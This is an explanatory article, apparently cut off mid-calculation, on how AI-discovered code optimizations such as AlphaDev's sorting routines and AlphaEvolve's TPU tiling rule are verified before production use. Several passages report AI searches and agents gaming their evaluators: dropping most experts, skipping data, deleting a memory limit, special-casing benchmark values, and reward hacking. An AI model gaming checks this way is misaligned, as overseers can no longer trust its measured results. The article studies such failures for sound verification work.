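# How AI-discovered optimizations were verified before entering production AI systems

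## What has to be checked, and what each kind of check can show

An AI-discovered optimization is a change that makes a computer system faster, smaller or more accurate and was found by an automated search or a language model rather than written by an engineer. It might be a new sorting routine, a rule for assigning jobs to machines in a data center, a chip layout, or a kernel, which is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an accelerator (a chip for heavy arithmetic, such as a graphics processor, or GPU). Some now run in the systems that train and serve AI models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes four attempts at Google to find such optimizations, all with one program that uses language models to rewrite code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test.

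Anyone who adopts an AI-discovered optimization accepts that the system's results are still correct and that the system is now better. These two claims need different evidence. A kernel can return correct results but slow the model down, or it can run twice as fast because it skips necessary work. For most optimizations, correctness means functional equivalence, where the new version gives the same output as the reference implementation (the existing, trusted version) on every allowed input. A new neural-network architecture has no such reference because it is meant to produce different outputs, so the two claims more or less become one about measured quality.

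### Why the search's own score is not enough

The search evaluator is the automatic test that scores candidates during the search. An acceptance check is a test or review that someone applies to the finished candidate before adopting it. The winning candidate has already passed the evaluator's tests with the best score, which can be mistaken for passing an acceptance check.

When an engineer writes code and then tests it, a bug gets through only if it happens to be one the test doesn't catch. A search tries hundreds or thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that score best, so if the evaluator fails to penalize an easy way of raising the score, candidates that exploit it accumulate. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, ran into this repeatedly when they used language models to improve computer systems. One task was to spread the experts in a mixture-of-experts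 model evenly over GPUs. In such a model, each input passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A candidate achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. In another task, which was to transfer data cheaply between clouds, a candidate cut the cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve report the same problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited leaks in the verifier, and *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that the most time-consuming work was getting the scoring procedure to match the intended goal.

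These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, counted cases among kernels that three language models optimized for Apple GPUs on 22 tasks. The loop kept a new kernel only if it beat the current one on the search settings, and at the end Gallego ran each winner once on a setting that the search had never used. Of 53 kernels that had gained at least 5% in the search, 16 did not keep the gain on the new setting. One ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel in the search and 0.90 times as fast outside it. Because a certain parameter was always 2 in the benchmark, the model had written a fast path for that value alone. Nobody had told any of the models to game the test. Two of the 16 kernels gave wrong answers on the new setting, so the first claim can fail this way as well as the second. Two others were real improvements, but the gain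 didn't show on the new setting because memory was already the bottleneck there.

### Checks on correctness

The usual check on a kernel is differential testing: run the new version and the reference on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The inputs are normally random numbers, and the comparison allows a tolerance, the numerical difference from the reference that the test still accepts. In PyTorch, the software library that supplies many of the references, an output *x* passes against a reference value *y* if

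|*x* − *y*| ≤ atol + rtol · |*y*|

where atol is a fixed allowance and rtol an allowance that grows with the size of the reference value.

Checks can't simply require an optimized program to match the original's outputs exactly, because computers round. For example, 32-bit floating point, a standard number format, holds about seven significant decimal digits, and near 100 million the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. A program that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right in this format gets 0, because 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. A program that subtracts first and then adds the 1 gets 1. The two programs compute the same sum in a different order, so neither has a bug in the ordinary sense.

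Kernels add up long lists of numbers, and most ways of speeding them up change the order of addition. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that even the tile size, the size of the blocks into which a kernel cuts a matrix, can change this order. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) say in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that optimized kernels almost never match the reference bit for bit. Some parallel programs even give different results from one run to the next, which *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) identifies as an obstacle to testing them.

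The tester has to decide how far an optimized version's output may differ from the reference, and a real bug can fall within that tolerance. Driscoll and colleagues give the example of an optimization that wrongly drops a clipping step, which caps extreme values. The outputs may look acceptable on some test inputs even though the model as a whole becomes less accurate. A few faults are wrong under any tolerance, and a tester can look for them directly. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists, among others, kernels that crash and kernels that return an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result).

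The larger gap is in untested inputs. KernelBench, a benchmark for kernels that language models write, tests them on five random inputs, all with the same array dimensions and number format. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted known bugs in a set of kernels to see which ones this type of check would miss. One bug, in softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into proportions), appeared when rows were 3 numbers wide but not when they were 256 wide, because it affected only the leftover part of a row that does not fill a whole block. Because Sarkar chose the bugs, the experiment shows what a narrow test can miss but doesn't measure how often language models make these mistakes. Even tests with more inputs can miss a data race, in which two threads access the same memory without coordinating and the result depends on which gets there first.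 The bad ordering may be so rare that it never occurs during testing.

Exhaustive testing tries every allowed input instead of a sample. A function of one 16-bit number has 65,536 inputs, which a computer can test quickly. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests per second, and a matrix multiplication may take millions of numbers as input. The method is therefore practical only for small programs, or for programs regular enough that a few inputs can represent all the rest. For example, a routine that only compares and moves its inputs must treat 1, 2, 3 just as it treats 10, 20, 30. Even a complete test can miss errors if the set of allowed inputs is defined incorrectly, and if the reference contains a mistake, a program that reproduces it will pass.

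Another approach is to restrict the search to choices that cannot make the result invalid, so that any optimization it finds is correct by construction. For example, ordinary code might first list the machines able to run a job, and the discovered rule might only rank that list. However bad the ranking, the job lands on a machine that can run it. Novikov and colleagues describe Google's scheduling rule this way, though they call it "effectively correct by construction". The hedge seems right, because a job on a valid machine can still be badly placed.

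 (Correction: that last sentence should end "and the hedge is fair, since a job on a valid machine can still be badly placed.")

How much a restriction protects depends on which code the language model may edit. In a task about placing models on GPUs, Cheng and colleagues at first let the language model rewrite the whole file. It deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on without a limit. When it could edit only a marked block, it could no longer remove the limit. Cheng and colleagues call this "correctness by construction" too, but it is a weaker guarantee because it covers only the code outside the block. A restriction can also preserve the formula without preserving the exact numerical result. For example, a search that may change only tile sizes still reorders the additions, which can change the rounding.

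A proof covers every allowed input without running the code on any of them. Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, runs the two kernels being compared on symbols instead of numbers. This produces a formula for each output, and Volta then decides whether the formulas are equal. It also reports data races, and a theorem guarantees that its verdict holds for every order in which the threads might run. *LARK* (2026) presents a system that works in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The system rejects a kernel unless it can prove that the kernel is equivalent to the PyTorch original, has no races or faults, and always finishes.

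Both systems assume exact arithmetic, but the chip's arithmetic is not exact. The plain way to compute softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. A more careful version first subtracts the largest score from every score. Volta proves that the two are equal over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, *e*⁸⁹ is too large to represent, so a score of 89 breaks the plain version but not the careful one. A crude random test with large scores would catch this difference, which the proof cannot, so the order of strength given here is only rough. Volta also requires array sizes to be specified in advance, so its proof for one size does not extend to another.

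### Checks on performance

The search benchmark is the weakest evidence of a gain, even when nobody has gamed it. If a thousand candidates all run at exactly the old speed, and random timing noise has a standard deviation of 1%, the luckiest candidate will typically look about 3% faster. Repeated timing reduces this error. Gallego took the median of ten runs after three warm-ups, and did that three times. But repetition doesn't help when the benchmark is a proxy metric, as it often is. A proxy metric is an easier measurement used in place of the quantity that matters, such as a simulator's result instead of a data center's, or the speed of one kernel instead of the speed of a training run. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing candidates in a cascade, from a simple cost model through more detailed simulators to the real system, so that only promising ones reach the more demanding tests.

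A held-out set consists of inputs or workloads that the developers keep out of the search and use only to test whether a gain generalizes. A gain on this set is good evidence against overfitting as long as the set stays hidden. In three of Gallego's tasks, the description given to the models disclosed the held-out setting by mistake. One winner, for the hash function Keccak, contained a special branch for that setting and ran 15.7 times as fast there as the starting kernel. When Gallego removed the disclosure and ran the three tasks again, the special branches disappeared. In one case a held-out speedup of 2.31 fell to 0.68, which is a slowdown, although the overall pass rate stayed flat. Reusing a test set also makes its scores less reliable. By Gallego's analysis, after *k* yes-or-no comparisons on *N* test cases, a score can exceed its true value by an amount of order √(*k*/*N*).

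End-to-end measurement times the whole job. If a kernel takes a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the job's running time falls by a fraction *f*(1 − 1/*s*), which is often small. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made a Gemini kernel 23% faster on average and cut training time by 1%. Sometimes the gain disappears entirely in the full job. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had several AI agents optimize kernels for speed in isolation, then put the kernels into the training loops of a language model and two image models. Depending on the agent, they classed between 32% and 55% of 38 kernel-and-model pairs as reward hacking, their term for a measured gain without a matching gain in the intended result. The sample is small and the agents are the company's own, but the formula also predicts smaller gains in the full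 job.

Even a full-scale test uses workloads that someone chose. In a staged rollout, the operator releases the change to a small part of the live system and measures it there before widening the release. The rest of the system serves as a comparison under the same conditions, and a bad change does limited damage. A small rollout can miss problems that appear only at scale or in an unusual week. Measurement after deployment can reveal those problems, and it is the only direct evidence of the benefit the operator gets. By then, though, the comparison group may be gone, and hardware and workloads keep changing, so it can be hard to tell how much of an improvement the optimization caused.

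### From proposal to measured use

Reports about these systems often fail to distinguish five stages. An optimization is proposed when the search returns it with a score, and validated when it has passed acceptance checks. It is merged when it enters the code base or the design that people build from. It is deployed when production systems run it, and measured in use when someone has measured its effect in production. An optimization can reach one stage without reaching the next, as when merged code is never used or nobody measures the effect of a deployed change. On chips, a merged circuit must also pass sign-off, the final set of checks before manufacture.

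Outsiders can repeat the earlier tests if the developer publishes the code and they have the right hardware. For claims about the last two stages, they usually have to rely on the operator's report, because nobody outside Google, for example, can measure Google's fleet.

The AlphaEvolve paper introduces all four of its engineering cases as improvements to "mission-critical infrastructure", although they had reached different stages. Novikov and colleagues report that the scheduling rule was rolled out across the fleet and that they measured its effect afterwards. The tiling rule is in production, but they call the 1% saving in training time "corresponding" to the kernel speedup, so it is unclear whether anyone measured the saving in live training runs. The circuit change had been added to the design of a forthcoming chip. For the attention kernel, they report tests, expert review and a speedup,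 but no deployment.

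## AlphaDev's sorting routines in the LLVM C++ library

Sorting a very short list is one of the few tasks where a test can cover every possible input. AlphaDev, a search program from Google DeepMind, found new routines for sorting three, four and five elements. In April 2022, LLVM, an open-source compiler and library project, added C++ versions of them to its standard library, libc++. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, describes the method.

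These routines matter even though they sort at most five elements. The library's general sorting function, std::sort, splits a long list into shorter and shorter pieces and uses the routines on the shortest ones, so sorting a million numbers runs them very many times.

### How AlphaDev searched

AlphaDev wrote its programs in assembly language, where each instruction is one basic step of the processor. An instruction might copy a value between memory and a register (a storage slot inside the processor), compare two values, or copy a value only if the last comparison had a certain result (a conditional move). Mankowitz and colleagues turned the task into a single-player game in which each turn adds one instruction to the end of the program. Before each turn, AlphaDev receives the program so far and the contents of memory and registers after that program has run on a set of test inputs.

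AlphaDev extends AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind game-playing program, and learns to play by reinforcement learning, using rewards for its own attempts. A neural network proposes promising instructions and predicts the final reward. A tree search uses those predictions to look several moves ahead, and the network then trains on the finished games.

The reward combined correctness with speed. The game tested correctness by running the program on test sequences and comparing the outputs with the sorted sequences. For speed, it used either the program's length or its measured running time (latency). Mankowitz and colleagues checked how well length predicted running time. For routines that sort a fixed number of elements, from three to seven, the correlation was at least 0.98. Length was a less reliable proxy for routines that accept a varying number of elements, because these need branches, points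 where the processor chooses which instruction to run next. The correlation was 0.65 for routines taking up to three elements, −0.02 for up to four and −0.68 for up to five, so longer programs tended to be faster in the last group.

For those routines, AlphaDev instead optimized for measured running time. Each measurement covered 10,000 random inputs. The score was the fifth percentile of many measurements, because interference from other processes almost always makes a program look slower. The team used ten machines during the search and 100 for the final comparison. AlphaDev timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated and used its network to predict the running times of the rest.

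LLVM adopted only the fixed-length routines. The human benchmarks for these were sorting networks, fixed sequences of steps that each put two values in order. AlphaDev's shortest programs used 17 instructions for three elements and 42 for five, compared with 18 and 46 for the human benchmarks. For four elements, both used 28. The team also proved by brute force that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three elements. The search covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with shortcuts. The same proof was infeasible for four elements.

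### The instruction AlphaDev removed

Call the three inputs *a*, *b* and *c*. The usual network has three steps:

1. Order *b* and *c*, giving a smaller value *lo* and a larger value *hi*.
2. Compare *a* with *hi*. The larger of the two is the largest of all three inputs. Call the smaller one *m*.
3. Compare *m* with *lo*, which settles the smallest and middle values.

In assembly, each step takes one copy, one comparison and two conditional moves. The copy preserves a value that the first conditional move may overwrite but the second still needs. With three instructions to load the inputs and three to store the results, the program has 3 + 3 × 4 + 3 = 18 instructions.

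AlphaDev's program omits the copy in step 3. At that point one register holds *m*, and another still holds the original *a*. The usual program copies *m* over *a*, then replaces the copy with *lo* if *lo* is smaller, which gives min(*m*, *lo*), or min(*a*, *hi*, *lo*). AlphaDev's program compares *a* directly with *lo*, which gives min(*a*, *lo*). The two results are equal because step 1 has already ensured that *lo* is no larger than *hi*.

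The middle value is also correct. If *a* is no larger than *lo*, the middle value is *lo*. Otherwise it is *m*, which is already in its register. With the input (5, 9, 2), *lo* is 2 and *hi* is 9, so *m* is 5. Because *a* is larger than *lo*, the program puts 2 first and leaves 5 in the middle. Mankowitz and colleagues call this saving the "AlphaDev swap move".

### Why thirteen tests are enough

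A program that only compares and moves values can detect only whether two values are equal or which is larger, so it rearranges all inputs with the same relative order in the same way. One test for each possible order is therefore enough. Three different values can come in six orders, and ties add seven more. Exactly two values are equal in six of these (three possible pairs, each either above or below the remaining value), and all three are equal in the seventh. That makes 13 tests for three elements, 75 for four and 541 for five. The 13 tests cover all of the roughly 8 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of three 32-bit integers.

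The tests with ties matter because they can catch errors that the other tests miss. If someone removed the copy from step 3 but kept the usual comparison of *m* with *lo*, the input (2, 1, 1) would give *lo* = *hi* = *m* = 1. Since *m* is not larger than *lo*, the program would treat *a* as the smallest value and return (2, 1, 2), losing one of the 1s. It would still sort all six orders without ties and the other six tied orders correctly.

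AlphaDev's correctness reward tested these sorting routines on every possible input order, including ties, so a perfect correctness score amounted to a proof that the assembly program sorts. Testing was not exhaustive for every routine AlphaDev optimized. The team also used it on a routine that decodes integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for structured data, and the result ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark. The team tested that routine's correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, although five bytes can take about a trillion different values.

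Testing every order takes more computation as lists grow. Six elements have 4,683 orders and seven have 47,293, enough to slow training considerably. Sorting networks can be tested with fewer lists because of the zero-one principle, which says that a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s correctly sorts every list. This would reduce the tests for seven elements to 128. But Mankowitz and colleagues found that the principle does not hold for assembly programs in general. They give a 26-instruction program that sorts every four-element list of 0s and 1s but cannot sort 4, 3, 2, 1.

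The principle fails because conditional moves can move values other than the two just compared. The team proved that it holds again if, roughly, a conditional move involves only values that lie between the two last compared. They also found a stricter condition that a program can check using only 0s and 1s. Limiting the search to programs that meet this stricter condition let AlphaDev handle up to eight elements, but it may rule out some shorter programs.

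### The public review at LLVM

AlphaDev's programs were written in assembly for x86 processors, but LLVM's C++ library, libc++, has to run on many kinds of processors, so the team translated them into C++. For sorting five elements, they started from a 43-instruction program instead of the 42-instruction one because it gave more efficient C++. The exhaustive tests had covered the assembly programs, so the C++ translation and its integration into std::sort needed separate tests.

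Marco Gelmi, who co-wrote the paper, submitted the patch, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, on January 24, 2022. He told reviewers that reinforcement learning had generated the functions and that they were for integers. He also reported that they sorted random integers faster on Intel, ARM and AMD processors (Gelmi, 2022). The review took about ten weeks, and much of it concerned the comparator, the function that decides which of two elements comes first. Programmers can supply their own comparator, for example to sort customers by age.

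One problem was that the new code made unnecessary copies of the comparator. LLVM already had a test meant to catch this, but the patch passed it. O'Dwyer (2022), reviewing the patch in the same thread, suspected that the test's data never reached the faulty code and asked Gelmi to check this and add a test case that reached it.

Speed was a bigger worry. The old routines could stop early when elements were already in order, whereas the new ones avoid branches but make more comparisons on average. This makes sorting faster when comparing two numbers takes one instruction, but slower when each comparison has to look up two large records. Gelmi was "pretty certain" that the patch would slow such sorts down. He had assumed that people rarely use complicated comparators on plain numbers, so limiting the patch to numbers would be enough. Dionne (2022) pointed out that someone might, and suggested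 using the new routines only with trivial comparators such as "less than". Gelmi agreed and changed the patch.

Reviewers also asked which data types the new routines should sort. Gelmi added floating-point numbers after benchmarking them. When a reviewer proposed other small types, Gelmi tried optional integers, which may be empty. Sorting four of them on the ARM processor took 14% longer than before, so he left such types out.

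Dionne also thought that LLVM's existing tests for std::sort "might be lacking quite a bit". At his request, Gelmi added tests on data that is not stored in one continuous block and on pairs of numbers. Gelmi noticed that the old tests checked only whether the output was in order, so a sort that replaced every element with 7 would have passed. The new tests also check that the output contains the same elements as the input.

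O'Dwyer, one of the reviewers, proposed holding the patch for a few months, partly because LLVM was about to write ranges::sort, a newer version of the function, and partly because he disliked how much the patch changed one existing test. Klauser (2022), another reviewer, committed the patch on April 8 without that delay.

LLVM's adopted version uses the new routines only when the elements are numbers no larger than a memory address, they sit side by side in memory, and the comparator is simple. Otherwise, std::sort still uses the older routines. The commit message lists Dionne and Klauser as reviewers, and neither wrote the AlphaDev paper. The acceptance check was public and done by people outside the team, although they relied on benchmark results that Gelmi supplied.

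### How much faster sorting became

Mankowitz and colleagues report that sorting became up to 70% faster for five elements and about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000. The paper's supplement breaks the results down by processor and data type. A minus sign means sorting took less time than before.

| Processor | Data type | 5 elements | 262,144 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 32-bit integer | −70.9% | −1.0% |
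| Intel Skylake | 64-bit integer | −71.0% | −1.3% |
| Intel Skylake | floating point | −71.1% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | 32-bit integer | −61.0% | −1.7% |
| ARMv8 | 64-bit integer | −59.1% | −0.5% |
| ARMv8 | floating point | −59.2% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | 32-bit integer | −69.7% | no clear change |
| AMD Zen 2 | 64-bit integer | −73.7% | −2.8% |
| AMD Zen 2 | floating point | −78.6% | −0.8% |

The 1.7% figure matches one row, for 32-bit integers on ARM. It is among the better results for long lists. On the Intel chip, floating-point sorting became slightly slower at almost every size from 16 elements up. The paper's main text overstates the results for long lists by claiming improvements for all three data types on all three processors.

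The percentage gain shrinks as lists get longer because the new routines work only on the shortest pieces. The times in the supplement must be averages per element, since no processor can sort 262,144 numbers in 61 nanoseconds. On the Intel chip with 32-bit integers, the new routines save roughly one nanosecond per element for most list lengths of 16 or more, while the total time per element rises from about 10 nanoseconds to 61 because longer lists need more rounds of splitting.

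Most of the gain on short lists probably came from avoiding branches rather than from the removed instruction. A processor predicts which way a branch will go and loses time when the prediction is wrong, as it often is on random data. The old routines used branches, while the new ones choose between values without branching, as sorting networks already did. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the lack of branches and the swap move, but the results for four elements suggest that the lack of branches contributed more. AlphaDev found nothing shorter than the known network there, and sorting four elements still took 57% to 75% less time. So LLVM could have had most of the improvement by adopting a human-designed network.

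Benchmarks on random numbers are also a poor guide to what a typical program gains. The 2022 article *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* mentions that Protocol Buffers often calls std::sort on fields that may already be nearly in order. The article's code for this task sorts memory addresses with a custom comparator, so it fails LLVM's conditions and gets no benefit from AlphaDev. The AlphaDev paper estimates that programs call the new routines trillions of times a day, but its timings come from benchmarks, not from live software.

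### Whether compilers still produce the discovered instructions

LLVM's library contains C++ code, and the instructions produced from it depend on the compiler, so AlphaDev's exact 17 instructions may never appear in a finished program. They cannot appear in programs for ARM processors, which have a different instruction set. The C++ version still cut the time to sort three to five elements on ARM by 49% to 61%, so the exact instructions were not necessary for the gain.

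Whether the compiler avoids branches matters more. The C++ code picks between two values with a short conditional expression, which a compiler can turn into a conditional move or a branch. Klauser asked about this two days after Gelmi submitted the patch. The slower results for optional integers showed that the risk was real, since Gelmi traced them to the compiler not producing conditional moves. He wondered whether the library could use the new routines only where the compiler would produce such moves. The conditions that LLVM adopted depend instead on the data type and comparator, which only indirectly predict what the compiler will do.

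The outcome can therefore change with the compiler version, the processor and the optimization settings, even if nobody edits the sorting code. To know what a particular program runs, someone has to inspect its compiled code. A regression would be easy to miss because the program would still sort correctly, only more slowly.

Later changes to the library could also stop the new routines from running. When LLVM's developers wrote ranges::sort in June 2022, Klauser worried in the review that its custom comparator would interfere with branchless sorting (LLVM, 2022). Later versions of the file treat the standard comparators for ranges::sort as simple, so they can qualify for the branchless routines. In August 2024, LLVM's *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* reorganized the code that chooses between the old and new routines.

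### What broke in users' code

The AlphaDev routines were one of several changes to std::sort around that time. *A new implementation for std::sort* (Vaish and Mankowitz, 2023) lists three parts: introsort, BlockQuickSort and the small sorts found by reinforcement learning. Introsort guards against very slow cases by switching to another algorithm after too many rounds of splitting a list. BlockQuickSort changes how the function splits a list.

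The trouble came from ties, which are elements that compare as equal. If a program sorts the records (1, 1) and (1, 2) by their first number only, the C++ standard allows either order. But the old std::sort always gave the same order for the same input, and many tests at Google had come to depend on it. Some were golden tests, which compare a program's whole output with a saved copy. When the order of tied elements changed, these tests failed, and the engineers often couldn't tell whether the new output was wrong or merely different. According to *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond*, this made the migration almost impossible to automate.

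The new std::sort met the same specification as the old one, but the two were not strictly functionally equivalent. They differed in behavior that the specification left open, and some users depended on the old behavior.

Before changing the algorithm, Google's engineers added a debug mode to LLVM to expose code that relies on the order of tied elements. The mode shuffles the list before sorting it, so tied elements come out in a different order from one run to the next, and a test that depends on their order fails some of the time. Shuffling is too slow for normal use, so it runs only in debug builds.

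AlphaDev's routines are very unlikely to have caused these failures. They sort only plain numbers with simple comparators, and swapping two equal integers has no visible effect. The exception is floating-point zero, because 0 and −0 count as equal but are stored differently. The records that caused trouble had custom comparators, so the library sorted them with the older routines. Introsort can't explain many failures either, since only about one call in several thousand reached its fallback. The changes to splitting are the likelier cause, because they can affect the order of tied elements in ordinary lists.

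If LLVM had accepted the patch for all types and comparators, AlphaDev's routines could have caused the same problem. The reviewers restricted the patch to avoid slowdowns, but the restrictions also kept the new routines out of code that could be affected by a change in the order of equal elements.

### Equal or better routines by other means

When the paper came out, Google DeepMind (2023) described AlphaDev's algorithms as "surpassing those honed by scientists and engineers over decades". The evidence for that is mixed, and some of the results against it are in the paper itself. Mankowitz and colleagues also ran an older method, which makes random edits to a program and usually keeps those that improve it. Starting from nothing, it failed to find the best programs. When it started from a good known sorting network, it matched AlphaDev for three, four and five elements and used less computing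 power. The researchers argue that this starting point gives the older method a large advantage, and that AlphaDev still found faster routines when the task needed branches. But good networks were publicly available for the routines that LLVM adopted, so the older method could easily have started from them.

*Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents a simple C++ routine for sorting three elements and compares it with AlphaDev's. In a benchmark run, the simple routine took 260,922 nanoseconds and AlphaDev's took 272,347. Excluding the 75,740 nanoseconds of overhead in each time, AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer. Two later compilers turn the simple routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so a small difference in length may not decide which routine is faster. The timing is weak evidence because it comes from a single run on an online service, while the AlphaDev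 team used 100 machines for its final measurements. The claim of a shorter program in the paper's title need not contradict the brute-force proof, which covers only the subset of x86 instructions that AlphaDev could use.

Another outside test used AlphaDev's networks in a separate implementation of quicksort, the splitting method that std::sort builds on. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports that using them for pieces of three to eight elements made sorting 10,000 random numbers about 1.25 times as fast, with smaller gains on longer lists. Using them only for three to five elements, the sizes that LLVM adopted, made a negligible difference on random lists but made sorting 1.5 times as fast on already sorted lists of 10,000 elements. The result for random lists is consistent with LLVM's benchmarks, which showed a gain of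 only a percent or two on long lists.

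## AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini training

AlphaDev's developers could test every possible order of five numbers, but there are too many pairs of large matrices to test them all. When Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini, its family of language models, it kept the multiplication itself unchanged and had AlphaEvolve search only for a better rule for choosing tile sizes, the dimensions of the blocks into which the kernel divides its matrices. Novikov and colleagues report that the resulting rule, now in production, sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

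### How AlphaEvolve searches

A user gives AlphaEvolve a program, which can be crude as long as it runs, and an evaluation function. Comments in the program mark the only blocks that AlphaEvolve may edit. The evaluation function runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. If the goal is speed, the score might be the negative of the running time.

The search then repeats four steps:

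1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent, runs the evaluation function on the result, and stores promising programs with their scores.

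The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was faster and produced more candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was more capable and occasionally produced a better one. The database returns different kinds of programs as well as the highest scorers, because a search that only refines its current best program can get stuck.

Some evaluations take a lot of computing time, and Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours per candidate feasible. To save computing time, users can arrange the tests in a cascade like the one Cheng and colleagues recommend, with the tests that need the least computing first. For example, they might test a tiling rule on a few matrix shapes and then on the full set. A cascade doesn't make the final test stricter, and it can discard a candidate that would have done well in later tests. Novikov and colleagues don't specify whether the tiling search used one.

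According to the paper, automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid "any incorrect suggestions" from the language model, but this can be true only of errors that the evaluation function detects. For the tiling rule, the stated objective was running time, and the argument for correctness was based on what AlphaEvolve was allowed to edit.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on two mathematical tasks without letting it reuse earlier programs, and the results were worse. They report no such test for the tiling rule, so a simpler search might have found an equally good rule.

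### Why tile size matters

A TPU, Google's AI accelerator, has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory close to its arithmetic units. To multiply matrices A and B, the kernel copies a tile of each into the fast memory, multiplies the two tiles, and adds the result to a running total for one tile of the output. It then loads the next pair. Each tile of A or B contributes to many tiles of the output, so the kernel has to load it many times.

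JAX's *Matrix Multiplication*, a guide to writing TPU kernels with Google's JAX library, gives a formula for this traffic. If A has *m* rows and *k* columns, B has *k* rows and *n* columns, and each output tile has *r* rows and *c* columns, the kernel moves

*mkn*/*c* + *mkn*/*r* + *mn*

elements. The first term counts reads of A, the second counts reads of B, and the third counts writes of the output.

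For two 4096 × 4096 matrices and tiles of 128, each of the first two terms is 4096³/128, or about 537 million, so the kernel reads about 1.07 billion elements. The two matrices contain only 33.6 million elements, so the kernel reads each one 32 times. With tiles of 256, it reads each one 16 times, which halves the number of reads. In both cases, it also writes 16.8 million output elements.

Tiles have to fit in the fast memory, which limits their size. With 16-bit inputs and 32-bit running totals, tiles of 2048 need about 34 megabytes. JAX's *Writing TPU kernels with Pallas* lists this memory as 16 megabytes or more, so these tiles would be too large for some chips. The kernel also needs room to load the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones. Very large tiles also leave few steps, so waiting for the first load and the last write takes a larger share of the time.

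In JAX's timings on a TPU v5e, a 4096 × 4096 multiplication took 11.8 milliseconds (5.9% of the chip's peak speed) with 128 × 128 × 128 tiles and 0.9 milliseconds (78.5%) with 512 × 1024 × 1024 tiles. At the chip's rated memory speed, moving the 1.09 billion elements for the small tiles should take only about 2.7 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time is probably a fixed overhead for each of the kernel's 32,768 steps. A rule based only on the traffic formula would miss this overhead, which is a good reason to time candidates on real hardware.

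The best tile size also depends on the matrices. For 1024 × 1024 matrices, the same large tiles reached only 8.6% of peak speed, and the small ones reached 3.7%.

Engineers usually choose tile sizes in one of two ways. An autotuner times many sizes for each matrix shape and keeps the fastest, but it has to start again whenever a researcher changes the shape. A handwritten rule calculates the sizes from the shape, so it works immediately on new shapes, but it is hard to write because its author has to consider how much memory the surrounding operations need, what other work the kernel does, and how the compiler behaves. AlphaEvolve's task was to write a better rule.

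### What Google tested

Novikov and colleagues collected realistic matrix shapes automatically from people who used the kernel. AlphaEvolve used half of the shapes during the search, and the team held out the other half. The search measured running time on real TPUs and used the existing rule, designed by Google's experts, as the baseline.

Because the shapes came from actual work, the search was unlikely to favor sizes that nobody uses. Timing on real chips avoided simulator errors. Testing on the held-out half could reveal whether a rule chose good tile sizes only for the shapes used in the search.

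The held-out test was more demanding the more the two halves differed. People training similar models would use similar shapes, so the same layer could appear in both halves with slightly different batch sizes. The paper doesn't explain how the team divided the shapes. The held-out set also couldn't include shapes from models Google hadn't designed yet. A rule tuned for one generation of TPU may also work less well on the next.

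Timing a kernel separately can also miss slowdowns elsewhere in the training job. JAX's *How to Think About TPUs* describes loading the weights for a later operation into fast memory while the chip is still computing attention, so that the later operation doesn't have to wait for them. A kernel with larger tiles may run faster but leave less room for those weights, which could delay the later operation. Measuring the whole training job would show whether that happened.

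The comparison with the old rule also doesn't show how close the new one comes to the best possible tile sizes. *Waypoint* (2026) measured this more directly in a similar search, which used OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve, to find tiling rules for matrix multiplication on CPUs. The researchers first used their analytical model to find the best tile sizes for each shape, then scored every candidate rule against those. The CPU search didn't reproduce Google's result, but its scoring method would have shown how far AlphaEvolve's rule falls short of the best possible speed.

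Google also reports a saving in engineering time, though its accounts differ. According to the paper, days of automated experiments replaced "several months" of work by engineers. In the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, Novikov and colleagues write that the work replaced would have taken "weeks".

### What the 23% and 1% figures imply

Because a kernel that becomes *s* times as fast cuts the whole job's time by *f*(1 − 1/*s*), the two speed figures make it possible to estimate *f*, the kernel's original share of Gemini's training time. A "23% speedup" could mean that the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, in which case its running time fell by 18.7%:

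*f* = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%

It could also mean that the running time itself fell by 23%:

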